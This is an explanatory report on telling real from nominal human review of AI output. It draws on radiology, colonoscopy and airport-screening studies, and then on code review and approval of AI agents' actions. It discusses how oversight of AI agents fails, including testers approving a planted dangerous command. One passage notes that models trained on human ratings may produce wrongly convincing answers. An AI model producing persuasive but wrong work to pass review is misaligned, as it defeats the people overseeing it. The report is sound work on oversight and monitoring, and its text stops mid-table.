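Defensive agreement would lower override rates even if radiologists judged the advice just as well. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 scans, half of them correctly, and two radiologists are equally good at telling true flags from false ones. One follows the flags that seem right, while the other, fearing a lawsuit, rejects a flag only when almost certain that it is false.

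| | Follows own judgment | Fears a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags followed | 450 of 500 | 495 of 500 |
| Wrong flags followed | 100 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Override rate | 45% | 20.5% |
| Over-reliance | 20% | 60% |
| d′ | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The d′ is the same, so the second radiologist has only become more willing to accept advice. An auditor who saw half as many overrides and three times as much over-reliance might still suspect automation bias. The second radiologist finds 45 more bleeds, but 200 more patients who have none undergo further tests. A radiologist who accepted every flag would produce the same record as nominal review, even after examining each scan and privately disagreeing with many of the flags. Recording a first decision before the AI's output appeared would reveal the difference.

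This pressure applies mainly when the AI flags an abnormality. A radiologist who finds nothing on a scan that the AI has also cleared faces about the same liability as one working without AI, so these verdicts give radiologists no extra reason to search unmarked images. Yet in the mammography experiments, readers with AI missed many of the cancers that the software had left unmarked. Fear of liability could therefore discourage clinicians from overriding false alarms without reducing the errors they share with the AI.

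How far this happens in hospitals is unknown. The experiment measured the opinions of people who had read a short account, not what radiologists do, and real jurors also hear expert witnesses and deliberate. The American chest X-ray experiment gave little sign that fear of being sued shaped how radiologists used the AI, but they were reading past patients' X-rays for research, so a mistake could not have led to a lawsuit.

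In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, and for AI companies to carry insurance and disclose performance data. A shield that protected only clinicians who had followed the AI would make deferring to it even safer legally, while one that covered every decision involving AI could weaken the incentive to check its output. The performance data would help clinicians decide which flags to doubt and give them error rates to cite in court.

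### Credit for reading the scan twice

In a second experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same researchers tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects blame. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old whose CT scan showed a brain bleed that the AI flagged but the radiologist missed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse, and suffered permanent brain damage (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

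In one version, the radiologist examined the scan once, after seeing the AI's alert. In the other, the radiologist examined it first without the AI and then again with its output. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after the single reading, compared with 53% after the double reading. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 22-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

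The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so participants were crediting the procedure. That gives radiologists a legal reason to use sequential reading, which also produces a record of their first decision, something most hospitals lack. Bettelheim questions whether doctors have the time, but the veterinary radiologists who read in this order took no longer than those who saw the AI's output from the start.

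A double reading is only limited evidence of independent judgment, because radiologists in the Milan experiment often deferred to wrong advice even after reading first. A radiologist who knows the AI's output will follow could also rush the first reading, and a jury told only that there were two readings could not tell whether that had happened.

The record could also count against a radiologist who correctly reported a bleed and then withdrew the finding because the AI had found nothing. Neither experiment tested how jurors would respond to that. If they responded harshly, radiologists would have a reason to keep their first answers even when the AI's advice was good.

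## Which measures separate real review from nominal review

A law can require clinicians to review the AI's output, but a hospital must decide what evidence would show that they did. The cases so far provide seven kinds of evidence, from override rates to comparisons with AI output that clinicians never saw. An eighth, performance without AI, comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists working without AI detected precancerous growths in fewer patients after their centres started using AI than before.

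| Measure | What it needs | What it detects | How it misleads | Case that shows this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | AI outputs and final decisions | Clinicians who never depart from the AI | Good, needless and random overrides all count the same | Boston chest CT: reports differed from the AI on 84% of scans, but radiologists may never have looked at its output |
| Time spent | Automatic timings | Reviews too short to be real | Waiting looks like work, and easy cases take little time | German screening: a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged "normal", most of them easy |
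| Gaze | An eye tracker | Areas nobody looked at | Efficient search looks like neglect | Mammography: with AI, radiologists looked at less of the breast and detected cancer more accurately |
| Switches after a first decision | A decision recorded before the AI's output appears | Advice that changed a decision | Refusing to switch may be stubbornness | Dog X-rays: readers switched in 5% of disagreements, and the AI was right in about two-thirds of those that remained |
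| Rejection of wrong and correct advice | A reference standard and enough AI errors | Whether clinicians can tell wrong advice from correct advice | Clinicians can sort the advice by the AI's displayed confidence | Sepsis alerts: clinicians confirmed 71% of true alerts and 25% of false ones, but could see the software's probabilities |
| Adjudicated disagreement | Expert review of cases where clinician and AI differ | Which of the two is right more often | Shared errors never reach the experts | English chest X-rays: the AI and the reporter both recorded "normal" for 33 people with lung cancer |
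| Comparison with unseen AI output | AI results that clinicians cannot see | The AI's influence on a group | The groups may differ in other ways | German screening: radiologists found fewer cancers on tagged mammograms when the tag was visible, but they chose their own viewer |
| Unaided performance | Cases read without AI | Whether clinicians still have the skill | Workload and the mix of patients also affect it | Polish colonoscopy: detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% while the number of procedures nearly doubled |

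### Passing without judging the case

Suppose four clinicians each review the same 1,000 cases, 50 of which the AI gets wrong. The first signs each case immediately. The second waits a minute before signing each case. The third also waits a minute, and overrides 50 recommendations at random. The fourth is Clinician A from the earlier example, who assesses every case.

| | Time per case | Override rate | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | Overrides that experts would uphold |
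|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs at once | 2 seconds | 0% | 0% | 0% | None to review |
| Waits, then signs | 60 seconds | 0% | 0% | 0% | None to review |
| Waits, overrides at random | 60 seconds | 5% | 5% | 5% | 2 or 3 of 50 |
| Clinician A | 60 seconds | 5% | 80% | 1% | 40 of 50 |

Timings detect only the clinician who signs immediately. The override rate detects both clinicians who never disagree with the AI, and expert review of disagreements detects the one who overrides at random. A hospital that used the override rate and expert review together would therefore catch all three.

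That combination would still miss a clinician who overrides only obvious false alarms and signs off on everything else without reading it. If 10 of the 50 errors are obvious false alarms, the experts would uphold all 10 overrides, and an override rate of 1% would not seem unusual for good software. But the clinician's rejection rate for wrong advice would be only 20%.

The rates at which a clinician rejects wrong and correct AI advice are together the hardest measure to pass without judgment. The hospital needs to look at both, because a clinician who rejected everything would reject 100% of the wrong advice but also 100% of the correct advice. A clinician could still do well by accepting advice only when the AI displays high confidence, so some test cases should pair wrong advice with high confidence.

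A recorded first decision is easier to fake, because a hurried clinician can enter any answer and then either copy the AI or stick with that answer. To detect this, the hospital has to check whether the first decisions were accurate. Unaided tests measure skill but don't show whether clinicians use it in routine work. A radiologist can pass one in the morning and sign reports without reading them in the afternoon. Hiding the AI's output on some cases can help detect this. If a radiologist agrees with the AI in 90% of cases when its output is hidden and in 100% when it is visible, the radiologist is evidently deferring to the AI in cases where they would otherwise disagree. That could be sensible if the AI is usually right, so the gap is a reason to investigate, not proof of nominal review.

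Researchers often collect enough data to calculate both rejection rates but don't report the rates. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and later with it. The four consultants disagreed with the AI in 319 of 2,000 readings and were right in 145 of those. The nine junior residents disagreed in 838 of 4,500 and were right in 278.

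The published accuracy figures imply that these were the readings made with AI, and that the AI was wrong on about 74 of the 500 mammograms. The consultants therefore rejected about 49% of its wrong results and 10% of its correct ones, a d′ of 1.2. The junior residents rejected about 42% and 15%, a d′ of 0.8. The consultants agreed with the AI 84% of the time and the junior residents 81%, so an auditor who looked only at agreement would have had little reason to think the groups differed.

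Goh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which radiologists who correctly resisted wrong advice averaged 89 seconds, compared with 79 seconds overall. Real disagreement may take extra time, but a ten-second difference between averages can't identify a clinician who isn't reviewing cases.

Few studies still use measures that account for whether the AI was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust. Only 17 of those measured it through behaviour, such as overrides, and only 6 checked whether trust matched the AI's performance.

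### Rare errors

The better the software, the longer it takes to measure how often a clinician rejects wrong advice. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a clinician would have to read about 10,000 cases to encounter 100 naturally occurring errors. A radiologist who reads 4,000 cases a year would need two and a half years, and the supplier may have updated the software by then. Someone would also have to find out which of the results were wrong.

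The 95% margin of error for a rejection rate p measured on n wrong recommendations is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The table applies this to a clinician who rejects 80% of wrong advice.

| Wrong recommendations | Margin of error | Cases needed if the AI errs in 5% | Cases needed if it errs in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 points | 400 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 11 points | 1,000 | 5,000 |
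| 100 | 8 points | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 246 | 5 points | 4,920 | 24,600 |

With 50 AI errors, a hospital can distinguish a clinician who rejects 80% of wrong advice from one who rejects 50%, but not reliably from one who rejects 70%.

Detecting outright nominal review takes far fewer AI errors than measuring partial deference, which requires large samples and is what most of the experiments found. A clinician who signs everything will accept ten wrong recommendations in a row. One who rejects 80% of wrong advice would accept all ten about once in ten million attempts, and even one who rejects only half would do so about once in a thousand.

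### Planted errors and the airport precedent

A hospital that plants errors can collect 50 of them without waiting for 5,000 ordinary cases, and it knows the right answers in advance. Airports have long tested security staff in a similar way. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1% and 4% of the X-rays of passengers' bags. An officer who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a test. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without the added picture.

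Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million such tests, taken by 728 officers at one European airport over four years. They calculated the reliability of the scores, which is the share of variation between officers that reflects real differences rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 required an average of 125 tests per officer, 0.8 required 214 and 0.9 required 481. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. With 50 tests, reliability was below 0.5, so luck accounted for more than half the variation.

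The tests also became less informative with time. As detection rates rose, the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 grew from 93 to 189, because the officers' scores differed less from one another. The officers may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the pictures. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest pictures when the average score approaches 90%. A hospital would likewise have to stop using planted errors that everyone catches.

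Officers' scores on projected images predicted how well they found real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through security. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But officers found a smaller share of the real items than of the projected ones, so a score of 90% does not mean an officer would find 90% of real weapons.

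Some of the pictures were easy to recognise as tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), airport officers rated 600 of them and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, including 65% of those with weapons projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% of those with weapons projected into bags. Officers could learn to look for the flaw instead of the weapon. Similarly, clinicians could learn to recognise planted errors that differ from the software's usual mistakes, such as marks on tissue the real product never marks.

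The airport scores count hits and misses but not an officer's false alarms. A hospital can count false alarms too by planting correct advice as well as wrong advice on cases with known diagnoses.

Planted errors can also endanger patients. Airports can manage the equivalent risk by having the officer look at the bag again, but if a hospital replaced a correct warning with "normal" on a current patient's scan and the safeguard failed, the patient could go untreated. It is safer to use archived scans with proven diagnoses, present them under fictitious names and intercept the report before anyone can act on it.

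Tests can also change the behaviour they measure. People overlook rare targets more often than common ones, and airports use the added pictures partly to counteract this. If the AI errs in 1% of cases and the hospital plants errors in another 3%, clinicians will see about four times as many errors and may trust the software less. Their scores would then overstate how well they would do without the tests. This matters less in a permanent programme, because clinicians always work under those conditions, but the hospital should check whether they also reject more correct advice.

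The protocol in *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) includes a way to measure how much reviewers' error detection depends on being told to look for errors. Its steps are to establish the answer independently, keep a verified reference, introduce one known error, and compare results under neutral instructions with results under an explicit request to audit. A clinician who catches many more errors when asked to audit has the skill but doesn't ordinarily use it. The protocol's main example comes from organic chemistry, and the protocol would need validation with clinical cases before hospitals relied on it.

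### When the AI shapes the reference standard

A rejection rate for wrong advice is only as reliable as the standard used to decide when the AI was wrong. The signed report is the worst standard. Suppose the AI is wrong in 50 cases and the clinician follows it in 40 of them. An auditor who treats the signed report as the truth will count those 40 as correct advice. That leaves 10 errors, all of which the clinician rejected, so the rejection rate appears to be 100% when it is really 20%. If the clinician had accepted all of the AI's advice, the auditor would count no AI errors.

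The influence can be less obvious, as when doctors' own orders helped determine which patients counted as septic. It can also come from the AI's training labels. If an auditor scores clinicians against labels from the same source, the auditor may count a clinician's agreement with the AI as correct even when both the clinician and the AI are wrong.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, measured how much the choice of standard matters. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once without AI and once with it. The X-rays came from the same public collection whose labels the AI had learned from. The researchers scored the students' decisions against those labels and then against the judgments of a panel of one radiologist and two trainees, who saw neither the labels nor the AI's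 answers. The panel graded 23 X-rays as indeterminate, so the main comparison used the other 27.

| | Collection's labels, 50 X-rays | Panel, 27 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 60.4% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| Wrong advice followed | 52% | 35% |
| Correct advice followed | 73% | 85% |
| d′ | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The last three rows are new calculations from the published rates. The students could barely tell wrong advice from correct advice when the collection's labels determined which was which, but they did so fairly well when the panel decided. Baltay and colleagues express over-reliance as a share of all decisions made with AI, and that share halved from 15.6% to 7.8%.

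Slightly more than half of that drop came from leaving out the 23 indeterminate X-rays. The rest came from five X-rays that the collection had labelled healthy and the panel considered arthritic. On three of them the AI had also found arthritis, so 101 decisions to agree with it changed from over-reliance to appropriate reliance. On the other two the AI had found no arthritis, so 51 decisions changed from appropriate reliance to over-reliance.

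The AI's apparent benefit also depended on the reference standard. The gain in accuracy was significant when measured against the collection's labels, but not when measured against the panel's labels in the main analysis. Most of the gain against the collection's labels came from the 23 indeterminate X-rays, on which the AI moved students towards labels that the panel could not confirm.

The study did not find that the AI and the labels shared a bias. The AI matched the original label on 61% of the 28 X-rays where the panel disagreed with that label, compared with 82% of the others. The panel isn't necessarily right either, since its members agreed only slightly better than chance on the five-grade scale (a kappa of 0.18). The students had no medical training, so their rates may not apply to clinicians. But the scoring problem does apply, because the same decision by a clinician can also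 count as over-reliance under one set of labels and good judgment under another.

A hospital can reduce the problem by checking diagnoses against biopsies, later follow-up and the judgment of experts who have not seen the AI's output. Reporting results with and without the uncertain cases also helps. Even biopsies are not fully independent of the AI, because patients seldom get one after both the AI and the clinician have cleared them.

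### Fading skill

Clinicians who can no longer recognise a disease without AI will struggle to catch its errors, even if they review its output carefully. The Polish colonoscopy study is the best-known evidence that clinicians could lose this skill. In late 2021, four centres began using AI that marks possible growths during the procedure. They switched it on or off according to the date, so the same endoscopists still performed some colonoscopies without it.

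Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

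In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so fatigue or haste might explain the drop. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits. The number rose mainly because Poland's screening programme was suspended, which freed the centres to take more patients from waiting lists. That could have changed the mix of patients, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

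The drop also varied by endoscopist and by centre. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a change that could easily be chance. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not change, so the growths that endoscopists missed may mainly have been less dangerous ones.

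A Norwegian trial found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For less experienced endoscopists, the rate was 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment.

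Both results can be right. The Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish ones were still using it on other days, so the effect may last only while clinicians keep using AI. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would not have shown a decline in detecting them.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), replying to Budzyń and colleagues, call the change "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the AI does reliably and focus on other tasks. They consider this harmless if hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI fails. Another letter, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, cites an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less with AI, and suggests that they wait for its marks instead of searching. That habit might disappear once the AI was gone, whereas a lost skill would require retraining.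 But while the AI remains in use, either problem would make an endoscopist less likely to find what the AI misses.

The Polish figures are also a reason for a hospital to test its clinicians before it introduces AI. In the later period, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it, so the AI seemed to help, but both rates were below the 28.4% recorded before AI was introduced. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with it switched off.

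### A monitoring plan for one department

Suppose a breast imaging department has 10 radiologists who together read 40,000 mammograms a year. One radiologist reads each mammogram, and the AI is wrong in 1% of cases. The plan below uses timings from the consultants in Singapore, who took about 81 seconds per mammogram without AI and 70 seconds with it. The thresholds are suggestions that the department would need to adjust after its first year.

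Before the software goes live, each radiologist reads 100 archived mammograms without AI. Half come from women with cancer confirmed by biopsy, and half from women who remained free of cancer for two years. The department repeats the test every year with new cases.

Once the software is in use, it hides its output on a random 5% of mammograms until the radiologist has recorded a decision. These 2,000 blind first reads show how often radiologists change their decision after seeing the AI's output, and how often their first decision matches the AI's. They also give radiologists regular practice reading mammograms without AI.

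Each radiologist also receives 100 planted tests a year, scattered through the ordinary worklist. These are archived mammograms with proven diagnoses, half shown with wrong AI output and half with correct. Every mammogram appears with wrong output for five radiologists and correct output for the other five, so difficult cases can't distort the comparison. The tests make up 2.4% of the worklist, within the range that airports use. As soon as the radiologist signs the report, the system reveals the test and deletes the report.

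If half the tests show cancer, radiologists will see 500 planted cancers a year, compared with about 240 real ones at a rate of six per 1,000 women. The extra cancers could make radiologists more vigilant but also lead them to recall more healthy women, so the department should watch its recall rate.

Two breast radiologists from another hospital adjudicate, and a third decides when they disagree. They see neither the AI's output nor the original reader's name. If the first decision differs from the AI's result in 10% of the blind first reads, they review those 200 cases and a random 200 in which the first decision matched the AI's result. To look for missed cancers, the department later adds the earlier mammograms of women who appear in the cancer register. The planted tests need no adjudication.

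| Element | Readings a year | Radiologists' time a year |
|---|---|---|
| Blind first reads | 2,000 | 6 to 45 hours extra |
| Planted tests | 1,000 | 19 hours |
| Unaided test | 1,000 | 23 hours |
| Adjudication | 800 | 18 hours |
| Total | | 66 to 105 hours |

Unaided reading takes 11 seconds longer per mammogram, so the blind first reads add 6 hours if that is the only extra time. They add 45 hours if radiologists read every mammogram a second time after seeing the AI's output. Someone also has to prepare 200 archived cases a year, which would take 50 hours at 15 minutes each.

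The department's ordinary reading takes about 780 hours a year, so the plan would add 8% to 14% to that. At the Singapore speeds, the software saves about 120 hours a year, and monitoring would use between half and nearly nine-tenths of that saving. The real saving may be smaller, because the radiologists in Singapore always did their AI-assisted reading second and may have become faster with practice.

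With 500 planted errors, the department can estimate its overall rejection rate to within about 4 points, though the margin is somewhat wider because colleagues read the same cases. The department should act if accuracy on the cases with wrong advice is more than 10 points below accuracy on the unaided test, or if unaided accuracy falls by more than 10 points. A smaller change may only mean that this year's cases were harder. If either threshold is crossed, the department could look for a cause in workload or screen layout, and increase the share of blind first reads in the meantime.

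A radiologist who rejects fewer than 30 of the 50 planted errors, or more than 15 of the 50 correct recommendations, should have a conversation about working conditions and take another set of tests. The score should not have consequences yet, since the airport data suggest that this requires about 200 tests. A radiologist whose true rejection rate for wrong advice is 80% would fall below 30 in about one year of testing out of 3,000. At a true rate of 50%, this would happen in nine years out of ten, but at 65% it would happen in only about one year out of five.

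If the department could adopt only one of these elements, it should choose the planted tests. They take 19 hours of reading a year, and a radiologist who signs everything would approve all 50 wrong recommendations.

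## Applying the measures to human oversight of other AI systems

Software engineers approve AI-written code, and users of AI agents approve the actions those agents propose. As with a radiologist's signature, the approval goes on record whether or not anyone judged the work. Laboratories and independent researchers published considerable data on both tasks in 2026, and some of it comes close to the better clinical measures.

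### Who reviews AI-written code

On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, programmers and now AI coding agents propose changes to a program by opening pull requests. Others can inspect and comment on a change before someone merges it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted the recorded reviews in public projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). The last column is a new calculation from their counts.

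| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | At least one human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By AI agents, all projects | 33,596 | 61% | 16% |
| By AI agents, projects that also have human ones | 9,616 | 29% | 30% |
| By people, the same projects | 5,574 | 35% | 31% |

Much of the 61% in the first row reflects which projects use agents. Within the same projects, a human took part in reviewing about three in ten pull requests, whether an agent or a person had written them.

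However, 26% of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on humans' pull requests. Without these and other automated commands, there were 43 human comments per 100 agent pull requests and 74 per 100 human pull requests. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me).

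Duma and colleagues warn against treating review records as a measure of human oversight. The records can overstate or understate it. Oversight goes unrecorded, for example, when an engineer reads a change closely and merges it without commenting, or when the person who ran the agent checks the code before submitting it.

Counts of activity are no better. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than human ones, but that pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. It interprets the extra comments as a sign that reviewers engage more actively. But AI reviewers wrote 72% of the comments on agents' pull requests in Duma and colleagues' data, so the number of comments can rise without any more human attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites firmer evidence of human effort. In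 an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code, though the extra rounds could reflect either closer scrutiny or worse code.

Engineers report being stricter with AI-written changes than with human-written ones. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% who would block a human-written one.

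These are stated intentions, and an experiment that Rahman and colleagues summarise is less reassuring. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept code revisions labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. A team that relied on its engineers' general wariness of AI would therefore be poorly protected against errors in complex code.

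### Approving an agent's actions

Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, asked users for permission by default before running commands or changing files on their computers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

An approval rate of 97% could be sensible if 97% of the requests were harmless. The lower approval rate for plans may mean that users review individual requests less carefully, but a plan also gives them more to object to, and they may reject one just to have it reworded.

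Users' approval habits change with experience. jc-aiwiki, a site of notes on AI, summarises a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let an AI agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Experienced users seem to watch for problems instead of checking each step.

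The figures fit other explanations as well. *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study, notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the shift may come from people learning to change a setting. People who reach 750 sessions are also a self-selected group. And users have more occasion to interrupt an agent that no longer pauses for permission. To count the interruptions as good oversight, Anthropic would need to know how many stopped something harmful.

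Anthropic came closer to an answer by planting an error. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run even if the tester approved it.

Testers blocked the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which another AI model examines each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

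There is no figure for how often the testers rejected ordinary requests. If they approved 97% of them, as users do, their d′ (the measure of how well people tell right from wrong advice) was about 0.9 early in the session. If that approval rate stayed the same, d′ had fallen to about 0.2 after 50 requests. But if the testers had by then become so used to approving that they accepted 99.5% of ordinary requests, d′ would still have been about 0.9, and they would have become readier to approve everything without getting worse at spotting danger. A clearer warning might help testers who have become worse at spotting danger, while fewer requests might help those who have only become readier to approve.

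The 13.6% figure does not suggest careful review, even allowing for two caveats. Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for making the automated check the default. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, although they knew that someone was evaluating them.

### Translating the clinical measures

| Clinical measure | Review of AI-written code | Approval of an agent's actions |
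|---|---|---|
| First decision before seeing the AI's answer | The engineer writes down what the change should do and which cases could break it | The user lists the files, accounts and services the task should touch |
| Planted errors | Archived changes with a known fault added, which the system will not merge | A dangerous command shown in place of a real one, with nothing run |
| Adjudication | Other engineers re-examine a random sample of approvals and rejections | Experts grade a random sample of sessions afterwards |
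| Rejection rates | Share of faulty changes and share of sound changes rejected | Share of harmful requests and share of harmless requests rejected |

The first decision is the hardest to translate. A radiologist can read a mammogram before seeing the AI's opinion, but an engineer has no code to judge until the AI has written it. The nearest equivalent is for the engineer to decide beforehand what an acceptable answer would look like. Some engineers already go further by rewriting part of the logic themselves, which those in Rahman and colleagues' survey were more likely to do when checking an AI's work than when checking a person's. Where a second AI reviews the code, ordinary sequential reading is possible because the team can hide that AI's comments until the engineer has voted.

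Suppose a software team receives 1,000 AI-written changes in three months, and its engineers approve 940 and reject 60. The team has also slipped in 100 archived changes, 50 of which contain a planted fault. The engineers reject 30 of the 50 faulty changes (60%) and 2 of the 50 sound ones (4%), which gives a d′ of 2.0.

If the engineers treat real changes the same way, the team can estimate how many of the 1,000 were faulty. Calling that number F,

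60 = 0.60 × F + 0.04 × (1,000 − F)

which gives an F of about 36. The engineers would have rejected about 21 of the 36 and approved about 14. But this estimate is fragile. If their true rejection rate for sound changes is 6% instead of 4%, the same 60 rejections would imply that there were no faulty changes at all.

The team therefore asks other engineers to re-examine all 60 rejected changes and a random 200 of the approved ones, without telling them which are which. If the estimate is right, they should find about three faulty changes among the 200. Suppose they find 12, and confirm faults in 21 of the rejected changes. Twelve in 200 is 6%, so about 56 of the 940 approved changes were faulty.

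| | Planted tests | Real changes, after adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes rejected | 30 of 50 (60%) | 21 of about 77 (27%) |
| Sound changes rejected | 2 of 50 (4%) | 39 of about 923 (4%) |
| d′ | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Given sampling error alone, the true rate behind the 27% could be anywhere from about 18% to 40%, which is still well below 60%. The planted faults were evidently easier to spot than the real ones. If the team had not adjudicated approvals as well as rejections, it would have believed that its engineers caught most faults.

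### Work without a biopsy

The example assumes that the second group of engineers can tell which changes are faulty. In breast screening, a biopsy or a later screening round usually shows whether cancer was present, but software has no single equivalent, and automated tests catch only the failures someone thought to test for.

Later repairs are a partial substitute. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examines how often agents' merged changes need a follow-up fix, compared with people's. It also cites an analysis in which developers modified agents' code less often than human code, but more often to correct it than to adapt it to new needs. Counting follow-up fixes misses faults nobody has run into, and developers may leave code alone because it works or because no one uses it.

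The decision to merge is a poor standard for the same reason that a signed report is a poor standard for a scan. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests and found that 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI were merged, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. It concludes that AI reviewers produce noisy feedback and that human involvement improves outcomes. But a merged change can be faulty, and people may have chosen to review the more promising pull requests. Rejections are also hard to learn from, because most rejected pull requests from agents closed without any comment on the code, according to a study cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026).

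Some AI output may never have a reference standard. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that over-reliance is harder to detect when people defer to a language model on life choices, creative decisions or ethical questions, which have no agreed correct answer. An organisation could still test whether a reviewer checks facts by planting a false quotation in an AI-written policy memo, but a reviewer who catches every false quotation might accept any recommendation the memo makes.

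Outcomes can also come too late to be useful, since a team whose AI model changes every few months would be learning about a model it no longer uses.

### More work than people can read

The clinical measures mostly assume that someone looks at each case. When people look at only some of the work, the share of faults they catch depends on two rates:

share of faults caught = share of faulty work reviewed × rejection rate for faulty work

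Duma and colleagues found that 16% of the agents' pull requests had a human reviewer. If reviewers rejected 60% of the faulty ones they saw, and faulty ones were no likelier than others to be reviewed, they would catch about 10% of all faults. Training them to reject 90% would raise this only to 14%. Sending them the pull requests most likely to be faulty would help more. If the team could identify a sixth of the pull requests that contained half the faults, reviewers would catch 30% of all faults while still rejecting only 60% of the faulty ones they saw. An organisation that published only its reviewers' test scores would omit the more important rate, which is the share of faulty pull requests that reach a reviewer.

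Asking people to look at everything may not solve the problem. A user who spends 15 seconds on each of 200 daily requests from an agent spends 50 minutes on them in total, and vigilance in Anthropic's test was already low after 50 minutes. People may give more thought to fewer, larger decisions, such as whether to approve a whole plan.

Faulty work may also be unusually convincing. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so an answer that wrongly convinces the rater can earn a good score. A mammography AI, by contrast, fails on some images because they are difficult. Planted faults that an engineer invents in a few minutes will probably be easier to spot than faults that remain after training on ratings. It would be better to plant errors that the AI made itself and that several reviewers missed.

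### When the reviewer is less accurate than the AI

In most of the clinical experiments, the clinician had at least a reasonable chance of being right when the AI was wrong. That may become less common. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the company's study of MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026. The system works through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

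The physicians diagnosed the cases themselves and did not review the system's answers. The table estimates what review could achieve per 100 cases if the system's errors and the physicians' errors were unrelated.

| Per 100 cases | Very hard cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct if the physician always accepts the AI's answer | 83 | 80 |
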